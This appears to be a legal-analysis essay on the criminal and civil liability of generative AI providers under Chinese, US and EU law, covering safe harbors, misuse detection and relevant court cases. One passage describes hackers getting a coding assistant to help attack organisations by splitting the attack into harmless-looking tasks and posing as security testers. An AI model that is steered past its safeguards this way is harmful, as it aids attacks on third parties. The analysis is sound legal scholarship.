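The correction has to reach the model itself, because telling a chatbot that it is wrong does not fix the model. In *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, Song Haiyan and Wang Mo (2026) describe a chatbot that gave a user named Liang false information about a university campus and kept affirming it in the same conversation after Liang tried to correct it. Liang sued, and the operator was not held liable.

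A court also needs some idea of what a careful company would do. *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, covers training data, model security and safety measures, with an annex on how to assess them. But it is a recommended standard (GB/T), and the draft cybercrime law ties companies' duties only to the mandatory requirements of national standards. A company could therefore depart from the standard without breaching a duty covered by the refusal offence, although a judge might still use it as a guide to what is feasible.

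Cheng argues that if a court raises the duty of care while a technology is new and industry standards have not settled, it fixes an expectation before anyone knows whether it is sound, and may stifle the business. Cheng also thinks that courts can decline to hold a provider responsible if the regulator's demands are clearly disproportionate or technically impossible. By the logic of Cheng's livestreaming example, a missing filter would ordinarily be the company's fault, while leaving an account open could be an employee's fault.

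Suppliers differ most clearly in whether they can recall a model. Panattoni (2025) points out in *Generative AI and criminal law* that designers cannot monitor the misuse of downloadable models, while chat platforms can still monitor misuse. A publisher can delete its page and release a safer version, but the old copies will go on working, so an order concerning model weights is most useful before release.

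Two provisions of the draft cybercrime law would apply at that stage. Article 42 would require companies to assess the risk of criminal use before they launch new technology. Article 15 would require anyone who makes, sells or provides software that can break into or control computer systems to file with the police and the telecom authorities, and to register the real identities of buyers and users. The drafters probably had hacking kits in mind, but some models can now find and exploit security flaws. If the police read Article 15 to include these models, no company could lawfully publish their weights for anonymous download. The penalty would be an administrative fine of up to ten times the illegal gains, or up to 500,000 yuan (about 70,000 dollars) where the gains are small.

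### Hypothetical one: 100 million chats a month

If a hosted chatbot handles 100 million chats a month and one in every 10,000 contains a prohibited output, it produces 10,000 prohibited outputs a month, or about 333 a day. At that rate, it would pass the usual threshold for the large-scale spread of illegal information, 2,000 items, in about six days.

Better engineering does little to change this. If the company cut its error rate tenfold, it would still pass the threshold in two months. To stay below 2,000 items for a year, it would have to hold prohibited outputs to fewer than one in 600,000 chats. An equally careful small rival, with the original error rate but only 100,000 chats a month, would need more than 16 years to reach the threshold.

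A large service that misses the deadline in a correction order would reach the threshold six days later, so the threshold excludes no large service and only the need for a correction order limits liability.

The wording of the order is therefore decisive. Suppose the regulator orders the company to stop its chatbot from producing prohibited text, and the company installs the best filter it can find. Some prohibited text will still get through every day, and a judge who compares only the order with the result will find a breach. But the company has tried and partly failed, which is not a refusal. The offence fits a company that does nothing, or that makes only a token effort because it wants to protect its income.

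Causation also lowers the count. If the regulator ordered a filter that would have blocked half of the prohibited outputs, the company's refusal to install it caused only that half, about 167 a day, and the company passes the threshold after 12 days instead of six. If the filter would have blocked only one in twenty, the company takes four months to pass it. A court can find out which figure is closer, because an expert can run the filter over stored chats and count what it blocks. The effect of Qvod's caching would have been harder to test after the event.

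All of this assumes that a private reply counts as "spreading", which is doubtful. The count is even odder when a company supplies its model through a programming interface. If a thousand small apps using the same model each produce ten prohibited letters a month, no app operator comes near 2,000 items, but the model provider passes that threshold within a week, even though it knows least about the people who asked for the letters. When the model's weights run on private computers, nobody can count the items.

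### What each supplier knows

Whether the assistance offence fits a supplier depends mostly on what that supplier knows.

A chatbot company can read its users' conversations, within the limits of privacy law, and it often has a phone number and payment details for each account. A company that offers its model through an interface sees the text but may not know who wrote it, though it may know the app operator well. A publisher of model weights sees neither the text nor who wrote it. Like anyone who sells phones, it knows only that some of the people who get its product will be criminals.

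Shi's short conference paper, *Criminal Regulation of AI Crimes*, comes closest to proposing that Article 287-2 apply directly to AI developers. Shi would put the main criminal liability on a developer who deliberately leaves a loophole for stealing data, or who knows that the technology may be used for illegal purposes and builds nothing to block the risk. Companies that skip quality checks would share liability, and users would be liable for their own crimes.

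The loophole case is easy because that developer wants the crime to happen. The other half of the proposal is far too wide if "may be used" is read literally, because every developer of a general-purpose model knows that its model may be used for crime. Most of them would avoid liability only because the proposal also requires that the developer built nothing to block misuse. Liability would then depend on whether the company took precautions rather than on what it knew, and Article 287-2 contains no test of precautions. Shi also suggests that an AI system able to choose criminal acts by itself might count as having the required knowledge. It is hard to see what that would add, since a court has to establish what the company or its staff knew. Shi's suggestion that technical experts examine system logs for signs of the developer's intent is more practical.

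Deng's classification of online help offers a narrower basis for liability. Where a tool contributes very greatly to the crime, as with programs made specially for breaking into computers, Deng would let courts judge the supply of the tool independently. For other help, Deng would require prosecutors to prove that the helper knew, and investigators to verify that the conduct being helped was unlawful. A person who trains a model on phishing emails and sells it to phishers resembles the supplier of a break-in program. Supplying a general-purpose model belongs in the second category, even if the model writes phishing emails equally well.

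Companies that supply a model through an interface may also be liable for indirect help. Xie found that courts have convicted people who helped someone else assist a crime, and even people one step further removed. If a court applied that approach to AI, a model provider that kept serving an app operator it knew to be crooked could be guilty without knowing of any particular fraudster. That seems defensible if the provider really knows what the app is for, but not if the court infers that knowledge from the victims' losses, as Xie says courts have done in bank card cases.

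### Hypothetical two: 10 million accounts

Companies that look for misuse usually begin with an automated detector that scores accounts or conversations and flags the suspicious ones. In a hypothetical service with 10 million accounts, 1,000 belong to criminals. The detector catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Criminal accounts | Honest accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
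| Flagged | 900 | 99,990 | 100,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The detector flags about 100,900 accounts, with 111 honest customers for each criminal. Honest users outnumber criminals so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. Catching 99% of the criminals instead of 90% would hardly help. But if the detector wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 honest users, the list would shrink to about 1,900 accounts, nearly half of them criminal.

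A flag alone therefore does not establish knowledge, because odds of one in 112 fall far short of what Article 287-2 requires. The 2019 Interpretation does not list a flag among its specific signs of knowledge, though a prosecutor could invoke the open-ended last item. If, as Xie holds, the signs only support an inference, a judge would have to assess how strongly the flag points to a crime. The judge would need the detector's error rate and the proportion of criminals among its users, and the second figure is usually a guess.

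The list as a whole is more awkward for the company. Its managers can be almost certain that it contains some 900 criminals, but they do not know which accounts belong to them. If general knowledge of this kind were enough, every large bank and telecom company would be committing the offence every day. But a manager who receives the list and does nothing with it is, at least morally, in a worse position than one who never had it.

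Staff could check the list in about 8,400 hours at five minutes an account, a year's work for fewer than five people. A company with 10 million accounts can afford that. If the detector produced a new list of the same length every month, the company would need about 56 reviewers, which is a serious cost for a small firm but a minor one for a very large firm.

Once a reviewer has read the messages and concluded that an account is running a rental scam, the company knows of a particular crime by a particular customer. If it then keeps the account open, the assistance offence fits it about as well as it fits a web host that keeps a fraudster's page online. The reviewer may be a junior contractor, however, and Cheng would attribute an employee's failure to the company only if it resulted from something the company authorised, tolerated or built into the way it works. If the reviewer reports the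 scam and a manager ignores the report, responsibility moves to the manager. A reviewer who hides the scam against clear instructions does not make the company guilty.

If courts treated a detector's flag as knowledge, a company that ran no detector would be at less legal risk than one that did. The monitoring duty in the draft cybercrime law would remove that advantage, and the police ministry calls service providers the "first line of defence" in its explanatory note. But a company that reported every flag to the police to protect itself would send them 112 names for each real offender.

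### Detecting misuse in practice

The error rates in the hypothetical are assumptions. Companies' own misuse reports can't supply measured rates, because they cover only the accounts a company caught, and calculating a catch rate also requires the number it missed.

A 2025 case shows how a supplier's suspicion can turn into knowledge. In November, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used its coding assistant to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, and pretended to work for a security firm testing defences. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, spent about ten days establishing its extent, closed the accounts as it identified them and informed the authorities.

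A filter that checks one request at a time will often miss an operation of this sort, since the pattern appears only across many requests. A company that hosts the model can look for the pattern, and this one found it after some of the break-ins had succeeded. A court deciding when the company knew would have to choose a date between the first alert and the end of the investigation. The later date is fairer unless the company delayed its investigation, in which case the earlier one is. If the hackers had run downloaded weights on their own machines, the publisher could not have seen the pattern.

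### Negligence, data crimes and design

Yuan Bin and Xue Liming (2024), in *生成式人工智能的刑法规制问题研究*, reject both offences as a basis for prosecuting companies that provide generative AI, along with Article 285(3), the older crime of supplying tools for breaking into computers. They propose instead to hold providers liable for negligence, judged mainly by whether the provider took the care the situation required and less by whether it foresaw the harm. They call for legislation to set out the basis of that liability.

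Shi attributes to them the view that supplying an AI tool is in essence a neutral technical act. They are probably right about ordinary misuse under the assistance offence, because a provider rarely knows enough to be liable. But nothing in the wording of the refusal offence excludes a chatbot company that ignores a lawful, feasible order, and the neutrality argument is weak once a regulator has told the company exactly what to fix.

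Negligence better describes the typical failure, in which a company releases a model without adequate testing or never reads the complaints it receives. But without a new offence, a company that negligently provides a scam-writing app commits no crime, because fraud and both special offences require intent. The legislature would also have to decide how much care is enough, which regulators now decide in individual orders.

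*大模型刑事风险的数据犯罪规制模式* (2025), published in a journal of the Beijing Institute of Technology, treats the criminal risk of large models as fundamentally a data risk. It proposes regulating what companies do with data at the input, computing and output stages, and grading the risks as unacceptable, major or general. It also proposes a new crime of illegally processing data, which would require actual harm and carry penalties that rise in steps.

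The new crime suits a company that trains its model on stolen medical records, or whose chatbot outputs a stranger's bank details. It does little to address the rental scam, because nobody processes data unlawfully when the landlord types two lines about a flat and the model writes a pleasant letter. Treating the letter itself as illegal data would extend the crime to every harmful text, and the word "data" would no longer limit its scope.

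The offences are even harder to apply when harm occurs without a dishonest user. Yang Jianmin (2025), in *生成式人工智能对虚假信息犯罪制裁体系的挑战及其应对*, finds that China's offences on false information cannot deal effectively with cases where the AI itself makes up the falsehood. Yang sees no use in giving AI systems a limited legal personality, because their autonomy is also limited, and would focus on the people behind them. The assistance offence does not cover those people in such cases, because it requires a crime by someone else.

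Cheng would raise a platform's duties when its own design changes how a harm comes about. This test needs no new offence and can also be applied to AI models, though the result depends on the crime. Fraudsters wrote letters about flats that didn't exist long before chatbots, so a model is mostly a convenience for a fake landlord, unless it lets one person run hundreds of conversations at once. But a model that writes working malicious code for someone who cannot program gives that person the ability to commit the crime. A company would then have a strong duty to watch for malware and a weaker one to watch for fraudulent letters, which seems about right.

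The test of whether the harm would have happened anyway has a gap when several companies sell similar models. Each company can argue that the criminal would have used a rival's model or a free download instead, and each may be right. If courts accept that argument, no supplier is responsible. If they compare the model with a world that has no such models, every supplier has changed the risk. A court would do better to look at how the company differs from its competitors, such as whether it left out a safeguard that others had.

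Cheng also ties the heavier duty to continuing control, so a provider must keep monitoring and correcting a risk if it can still direct how that risk develops. A company that hosts its model keeps this control, but a company that publishes the model's weights has it only until release. On Cheng's reasoning, the court should therefore examine the decision to release the weights and not the misuse that followed.

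European criminal law starts from a similar concern with control. Panattoni, of the University of Verona, separates malicious uses of generative AI from lawful services that turn out to be dangerous. People who deliberately build a service for crime, such as one for making fake nude pictures of real people, could be accomplices of their users. Panattoni sees two obstacles to punishing a company whose lawful service somebody misuses. Punishing it for making the service available risks criminalising "neutral behaviors", because material help alone does not make the company blameworthy. Punishing it for failing to prevent the crime requires a duty to act, which Panattoni did not find for operators of generative AI in EU or US law at the time of writing.

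China's refusal offence avoids the second obstacle because the duty comes from another law, and the correction order removes most doubt about whether the company could have foreseen the problem. Panattoni's other concerns still apply in full: many companies contribute to one harmful output, it is difficult to prove that proper conduct by any of them would have prevented it, and the standard of care is unsettled.

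Panattoni leaves room for criminal law, since civil and administrative remedies alone may prove insufficient in the long run, partly because some harms have no individual victim to sue. Panattoni would explore criminal liability for companies, rather than individual employees, where serious harm follows from an intentional or reckless breach of the required standard of care and the company profits from the activity. This liability would be wider than the refusal offence, because a company could be reckless before any regulator had written to it. It would also be more lenient towards staff, since the Chinese offence lets a court imprison the managers and employees directly responsible.

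## Safe harbors in the United States, the European Union and China's civil law

Panattoni's worry about punishing a company for offering a lawful service predates generative AI. Legislators faced it in the 1990s, when web hosts and message boards wanted to know who would be liable for what their users posted. They responded with safe harbors, which protect a provider from liability for other people's content, usually if it meets certain conditions. The United States has two main safe harbors, the EU has a set in a single regulation, and China has one in its civil law. The drafters of all these rules had in mind services that carry or store what somebody else has written.

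### Section 230: whose content it is

In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, largely because Prodigy screened what its users wrote. The ruling made it safer for services to screen nothing, an incentive Congress removed the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its central sentence, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "any information provided by another information content provider". A separate clause protects services that remove offensive material in good faith.

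The protection does not depend on what the service knows. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone had posted adverts for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and given Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly, but a federal appeals court held that he could not sue it for reacting too slowly. So if a customer of an American web host advertises a flat that does not exist, a cheated tenant generally cannot recover the deposit from the host, even if the tenant had warned it.

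Most disputes are therefore about who provided the information. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it is a content provider, so one text can have two content providers. Holmes notes in *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, that the law does not protect service providers from responsibility for information they developed themselves.

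Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, so a federal prosecutor can charge the host if there is proof that it knowingly took part in the rental fraud. State prosecutors are more limited because the section also bars liability under any inconsistent state law, which includes criminal as well as civil liability, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF 2018). In 2018, Congress made an exception for state charges over sex trafficking and the promotion of prostitution.

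### Section 512: copyright notices

Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property. In 1998, Congress passed a separate safe harbor for copyright, Section 512 (U.S. Code, *Limitations on liability relating to material online*). It sets different conditions for transmitting, caching, hosting and linking to material.

A host is protected from liability for files it stores at a user's direction if it does not know that they infringe copyright, is not aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, and removes them quickly once it learns of them. If it can control the infringing activity, it must not profit directly from it. It must also name an agent to receive complaints and have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. If the user sends a counter-notice, the host restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. The Congressional Research Service's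 *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes these rules as a "grand bargain" between the content industries and internet companies, and notes that a host does not have to actively monitor its service for infringement.

The section limits money damages and injunctions and does not mention prosecution. A host that removes files when asked still faces little risk under criminal copyright law, because the law requires wilful infringement, which is hard to prove against such a company.

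### The EU hosting exemption

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers every kind of illegal content, from counterfeit goods to hate speech. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for information stored at a user's request if it has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal, or if it removes the content quickly once it knows. A criminal court must find actual knowledge, but in a damages claim a host can also lose the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

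The EU's exemptions apply to any type of liability, so they protect a host from prosecution as well as from lawsuits. None of the other three safe harbors expressly offers protection this broad. Under the preamble, a host does not lose protection just because it knows generally that some people use its service for illegal purposes. An American host in the same position is safe from the tenant's lawsuit but has no special protection from federal charges.

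In the EU, a notice about a particular page counts as knowledge if a diligent host could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. For example, a tenant who sends the host the web address of a fake rental listing and proof that the flat does not exist has probably given the host that knowledge. The host must then remove the page or face liability alongside the person who posted it.

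Article 8 bans any general obligation to monitor what users store or to look for signs of illegal activity. Courts and authorities can still order a host to end or prevent a particular infringement. Under Article 9, an order to remove content should cite its legal basis, give reasons, locate the content precisely and explain how to appeal. Under China's 2019 Interpretation, similar points are only factors for a judge to weigh. An order requiring a European host to monitor everything its users write would also conflict with Article 8, but China's draft cybercrime law would make that monitoring a statutory duty.

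### China's civil notice rule

China's safe harbor is in its Civil Code, in force since 2021. Under Article 1195, a person whose rights a user has infringed can send the provider a notice with preliminary evidence and their real identity. The provider must promptly forward the notice to the user and take necessary measures, such as deleting the post or disabling the link, based on the evidence and the type of service. If it does not, it is jointly liable with the user for the additional harm this causes. Article 1196 lets the user reply. If the complainant then neither sues nor goes to the authorities within a reasonable time, the provider must lift the measures.

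Under Article 1197 of China's Civil Code, a provider that knew or should have known of the infringement and failed to take necessary measures is jointly liable with the user, even if it received no notice.

These articles impose liability and contain no exemptions, but a host that responds promptly to notices and has no other reason to know of an infringement will normally not be liable. For copyright, a 2006 State Council regulation explicitly exempts providers from damages, under conditions that closely resemble those of Section 512. In a 2012 interpretation on online copyright, the Supreme People's Court also instructed judges not to find a provider at fault merely because it did not check users' uploads on its own initiative.

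China's civil law rules on safe harbors are mostly similar to the EU's, but its regulatory rules have required search companies to monitor public content in real time since 2016. A platform that checks nothing can therefore win a copyright case and still breach a regulator's rules through the same inaction. The regulator can then issue a correction order, and having answered every private notice is no defence to ignoring that order.

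China's civil safe harbor does not block a criminal prosecution. Prompt removal is good evidence that a provider did not intend to help a crime, but ignoring a notice can count against the provider, because an unanswered report is one of the signs from which a court may infer knowledge under the assistance offence.

### American rulings on generated text

All four rules assume that a user wrote the words and the provider carried them. If a chatbot writes the letter, its provider looks much more like an author.

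The closest American ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, in which victims of a scheme to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks sued Meta over the Facebook and Instagram ads that had drawn them in. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs alleged the scammers had used Meta's AI tool to write some of the false statements. On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court for Northern California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The tool would not have produced the text without the scammers' ideas, but in his view "that language is still the creation of Meta".

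On the same day, the same judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned the same type of scam. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads, but scammers alone had written them, so Section 230 applied. Together, the two rulings draw a usable line between spreading false content and writing it. However, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia drew the line differently in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations to a child.

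*Bouck* is a weaker precedent than it looks. The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so he assumed the plaintiffs' account was true. He dismissed the case in June because federal securities law displaces state-law claims of this type. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, which made their case one about securities fraud.

The March ruling also addressed what a company knows. Meta argued that no person had seen the ads because software had reviewed them. The judge answered that "even a cursory look" would have raised suspicion, and that giving the first check to a machine did not let Meta plead ignorance. Goldman finds this superficial because the judge did not consider when a machine's processing amounts to knowledge. Goldman is right that the question deserved more work. The answer should depend on what the machine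 processed, because a company learns very little from a detector's flag on one of 100,000 accounts, while an advert promising astronomical weekly returns is suspicious on its face.

In the letter-writing example, the model writes the letter, but the lie about the flat comes from the landlord. Under the reasoning in *Bouck*, the text would be the provider's own, so Section 230 would not protect it. The provider could reply that the only illegal part was the claim that the flat existed, which came from the landlord. That argument is reasonable if the model only polished what it was given. If the model invented favourable comments from former tenants, it helped to develop the fraud, at least for a civil claim.

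No court had settled by August 2026 whether Section 230 protects the outputs of generative AI in general. That month, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) called this an issue of first impression. Courts have been more willing to protect sites that use AI for moderation. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a California court held that a site keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate its users' posts.

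The company behind the companion app Character.AI had not invoked Section 230 in the litigation against it, and one commentator told Fortune (2025) that this was a kind of recognition that the defence was probably not valid for chatbots. The omission is weak evidence of that, since lawyers may drop an argument simply because they have a better one. Brown Political Review, a student journal, expected the first significant ruling on harm to a chatbot's user to come from *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 by the parents of a user who died by suicide.

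A provider with a good Section 230 defence may now have to wait longer for a court to accept it. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company refused protection under Section 230 cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects that services will face long and costly lawsuits before they can have them dismissed. The delay is worse for AI companies, because judges have treated how much a tool contributed to a text as a question of fact, which requires evidence.

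Bills in Congress would mostly limit AI providers' protection from liability. Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023 would have excluded generative AI from Section 230. In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under product liability rules. That December Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham led a bill to repeal Section 230 after a delay, which would remove the protection from ordinary websites too.

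### Germany's split over AI summaries

European courts have faced the same question in cases about search engines. In January 2026 somebody searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI summary above the results began with "yes", described the publisher as known for dubious practices such as subscription traps, and linked it to other companies it had no connection with. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

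The publisher complained in February, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. Three weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each breach.

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, and that it should be liable only for obvious violations it had been told about. The court rejected both arguments because the summary was in Google's own words, had its own structure, and included claims that none of the linked pages made. Google could check a summary against its sources without contacting anyone, but it could not check the truth of the pages themselves that way. The court also thought Google's approach would leave the publisher without a remedy, because no third-party website had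 made the statement and so there was none to sue. It therefore denied Google the protection of Article 6.

The court did not need the last finding to reach its result. As it explained, Article 6 allows orders to stop an infringement, so it could have issued the injunction against an ordinary host too. The finding would matter much more in a claim for damages or, in a more extreme case, a prosecution. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google said it would appeal.

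Four days later a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. It held that users understand AI summaries as digests of other websites, and that the search engine supplies only the technical framework. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers this reading, partly because treating every answer as the company's own statement could encourage companies to block too much. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Berlin court was deciding whether a summary is Google's commercial communication, and a summary can be Google's statement without being its advertising.

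Neither reading helps the letter-writing app much. The Berlin court relied on the fact that the summary was drawn from other people's websites, but a letter to a tenant has no such source. The provider would have to argue that the user's instructions make the whole letter the user's information.

The European Commission has not answered that either. On 31 August 2026 it classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), but most conversations remain outside that classification. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the classification covers the search function, which has 159.1 million users, and brings duties to assess and reduce risks, undergo audits and give researchers data.

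The alternative label, "very large online platform", could not have settled whether the hosting safe harbor covers a model's output. Article 6 protects information that a user supplied, so a court would still have to decide who supplied each disputed reply. The Next Web argued that the label would have brought the safe harbor with it and implied that the output is third-party material, which would have been awkward for the Commission.

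### The Ultraman cases and other Chinese rulings

Chinese civil courts have already decided such cases, looking closely at what each operator did. In two of them, the Chinese licensee of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued AI services over pictures of the character.

The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first case in February 2024. Users of a website could type a request for Ultraman and receive a picture. The website's operator had no image model of its own and bought the function from another company. The court held the operator liable for copying and adapting the character. It found the operator at fault for failing to provide a complaints channel, warn users about infringement and label its pictures, as Chinese rules on AI services require. It ordered the operator to filter prompts so that normal requests about Ultraman would no longer produce a similar picture, and awarded 10,000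 yuan (about 1,400 dollars). It refused to order the deletion of training data because the operator had not trained the model.

Like the letter-writing firm, the website ran an app on someone else's model. The order suits such a firm well because a small company can meet its standard, and compliance can be tested by typing in a few requests. The finding of fault would not carry over to the refusal offence, because departmental rules are enough to show carelessness in a civil case but rank too low to count under Article 286-1.

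The second case came from Hangzhou, where users of a platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman and trained small add-on models that could reliably reproduce the character. Others then used the add-ons. The Hangzhou Internet Court found that users, not the platform, had supplied the pictures and made the infringing images. But it held that the platform should have known about the infringement, because the character was famous and the platform profited from the service and could have prevented it. The platform was liable as a helper and had to pay 30,000 yuan. A higher court upheld the judgment in December 2024.

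The website in Guangzhou was liable for its own act, while the platform in Hangzhou was liable for its users' acts under the ordinary rule for hosts. The platform, however, could have avoided liability by taking reasonable measures in time.

An older case shows how a platform can lose its status as a host. A Chinese app let users create AI companions with the name and picture of a real celebrity, and teach them what to say. The Beijing Internet Court held that the operator was not a neutral technical service, because it had organised and encouraged the users' infringement through its design and algorithms. The Supreme People's Court published the case as a model in 2022. The reasoning resembles that of the Chenlong casino judgment, although the operator faced an apology and damages rather than prison.

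Courts have been more lenient about unintentional errors. In a case brought by a user named Liang, whom a chatbot had misinformed about a university campus, the Hangzhou Internet Court applied ordinary fault liability and refused to treat the chatbot as a defective product. It expected the operator to strictly control illegal content, but not to guarantee that every answer was true.

### Should a model provider have a safe harbor?

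The text of Section 230 supports protecting AI providers in the United States more strongly than critics allow. It covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which is a fair description of a chatbot summarising web pages. But that phrase only defines who counts as a service. The service must still show that another person provided the information, and the definition of a content provider covers anyone who helped to create it. Baughman (2026) argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that the section does not protect chatbots, and Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, the legislators who wrote it, said in 2023 that they opposed extending it to chatbots. Their later opinions do not bind courts, but they make it harder to claim that Congress had such tools in mind.

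A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026), a German site for constitutional scholars, argues that large AI providers should accept the risk-management duties in the EU's Digital Services Act and in return receive the protection from liability that it gives hosts. Otherwise, the Act covers an AI tool inside a social network but not a similar tool sold alone. It covers Grok on X, for example, which the Commission is investigating over nude images of women and children (Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The contributor concedes that it is debatable whether generated text is third-party content.

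The concession is serious, but a legislature could avoid the problem by openly protecting providers for what they could not have known, without pretending that they wrote nothing. Liability should then depend on whether the provider can check the content. Hosts have safe harbors because they cannot verify millions of posts. Google could compare its summary with the pages it cited, so the Munich court had good reason to hold it liable for the invented connection. The provider whose model wrote the rental letter cannot visit the flat, so for fraud its position is close to a host's, and liability should begin when somebody tells it about the customer. With instructions for building a weapon, the danger is clear from the text, so there is little reason to wait for a notice.

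Notice and removal would also need adapting, because the letter has already gone to the tenant by the time anyone complains. To qualify for a safe harbor, an AI provider would have to close the account and take reasonable steps to prevent repetition, similar to the filter the Guangzhou court ordered.

The table compares the existing rules. For Section 512 it covers hosting only.

| | Trigger for a duty to act | Knowledge that ends protection | Duty to monitor | Criminal reach | Cover for AI output |
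|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US) | None | None; the test is who provided the content | None | No shield against federal charges; shields against most state charges | Unsettled, and doubtful for newly written text |
| Section 512 (US) | Copyright owner's notice, or the host's own knowledge | Actual knowledge, or awareness of facts that make infringement apparent | None | Text limits civil remedies only | Probably none for what the host's own model generates |
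| Digital Services Act, Article 6 (EU) | Notice, own knowledge or an official order | Actual knowledge; for damages, awareness of telling facts is enough | No general duty | Shields against criminal liability too | Munich court refused it for search summaries; Berlin court closer to treating them as third-party content |
| Civil Code, Articles 1195–1197 (China) | Notice, or own knowledge | Knew or should have known | None presumed in copyright suits, but regulators impose one | No shield | Possible where users supply the material; refused where the service itself made the picture |

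## Criminal penalties and binding orders against providers in the West

A safe harbor gives a provider little protection if prosecutors can prove it knowingly took part in a customer's crime. Western courts imprison people for running services that criminals rely on, much as Chinese courts do under the assistance offence. Defying a regulator is less often a crime in the West, but it is one under British online safety law and American export law.

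### France's platform offence and the Telegram case

France created its closest equivalent to the assistance offence in January 2023. Under Article 323-3-2 of the Penal Code, an online platform operator commits a crime by knowingly allowing the sale of plainly illegal goods, content or services. As enacted, the offence carried up to five years in prison and a fine of 150,000 euros, or ten years and 500,000 euros for an organised group.

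Besides knowledge, the French platform offence requires that the operator either admit only users who connect through anonymising tools or break its legal duties to keep data that identify users and give them to the courts. China's Article 287-2 has no such condition, so a web host that keeps complete records but knowingly serves a fraudster can be guilty in China but falls outside the French platform offence. French prosecutors could still charge the host as an accomplice, because French law punishes anyone who knowingly helps someone commit a crime.

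The French offence also requires a sale, so it would cover a site where people sell fake nude pictures of their neighbours, but not the letter-writing app, because its dishonest customer sells nothing on it.

The offence became widely known in August 2024, when French police arrested Pavel Durov, co-founder and chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, at Le Bourget airport near Paris. Investigating judges placed Durov under formal investigation, a step that requires serious or consistent evidence but comes before any decision to hold a trial. The allegations include complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions and in spreading child abuse images, and refusing to give investigators information that the law entitled them to. Durov denies the allegations. The Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) describes the refusal to cooperate as perhaps the main allegation.

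The case had not reached trial by the summer of 2026. Internetua's *Павла Дурова понад шість годин допитували в Парижі у справі щодо Telegram* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports that investigators had questioned Durov for more than six hours and that his lawyers still saw no evidence for the accusations. It was his fourth questioning session, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026). On 31 July one of the lawyers told the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) that there was nothing to say about the continuing investigation.

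The accusations combine the two Chinese ideas of knowing help and refusal. But the refusal is narrower than in Article 286-1, because investigators ask for data about particular suspects and the company either hands it over or does not. A month after the arrest, Telegram announced that it would give authorities with valid legal requests the IP addresses and phone numbers of users who broke its rules. So before any court had decided whether Durov had done anything wrong, the arrest had achieved much of what a correction order might have demanded.

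### Knowing help in American law

Under the general US federal statute on aiding and abetting, a person who helps someone commit a federal crime faces the same punishment as the person who commits it. A helper in a large online fraud can face 20 years in prison, whereas the Chinese assistance offence carries at most three. But American prosecutors must prove more. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court required that the helper take an active part and intend to further the whole crime, knowing in advance what it involves.

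This makes the founder of the letter-writing firm a hard case. If the founder reads a customer's fraudulent messages and keeps the account open for the fee, Chinese law treats that indifference as intent. The *Rosemond* judges deliberately left the equivalent question open, using the example of a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the customer will use the weapon.

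General knowledge that criminals use a service is clearly not enough for liability. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for helping the Islamic State group by letting it use their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew that the group was among their users but had treated it like any other user. The case was civil, and a criminal court would hardly require less. The ruling would protect a chatbot company that knows only that its 10 million accounts include about 1,000 criminals.

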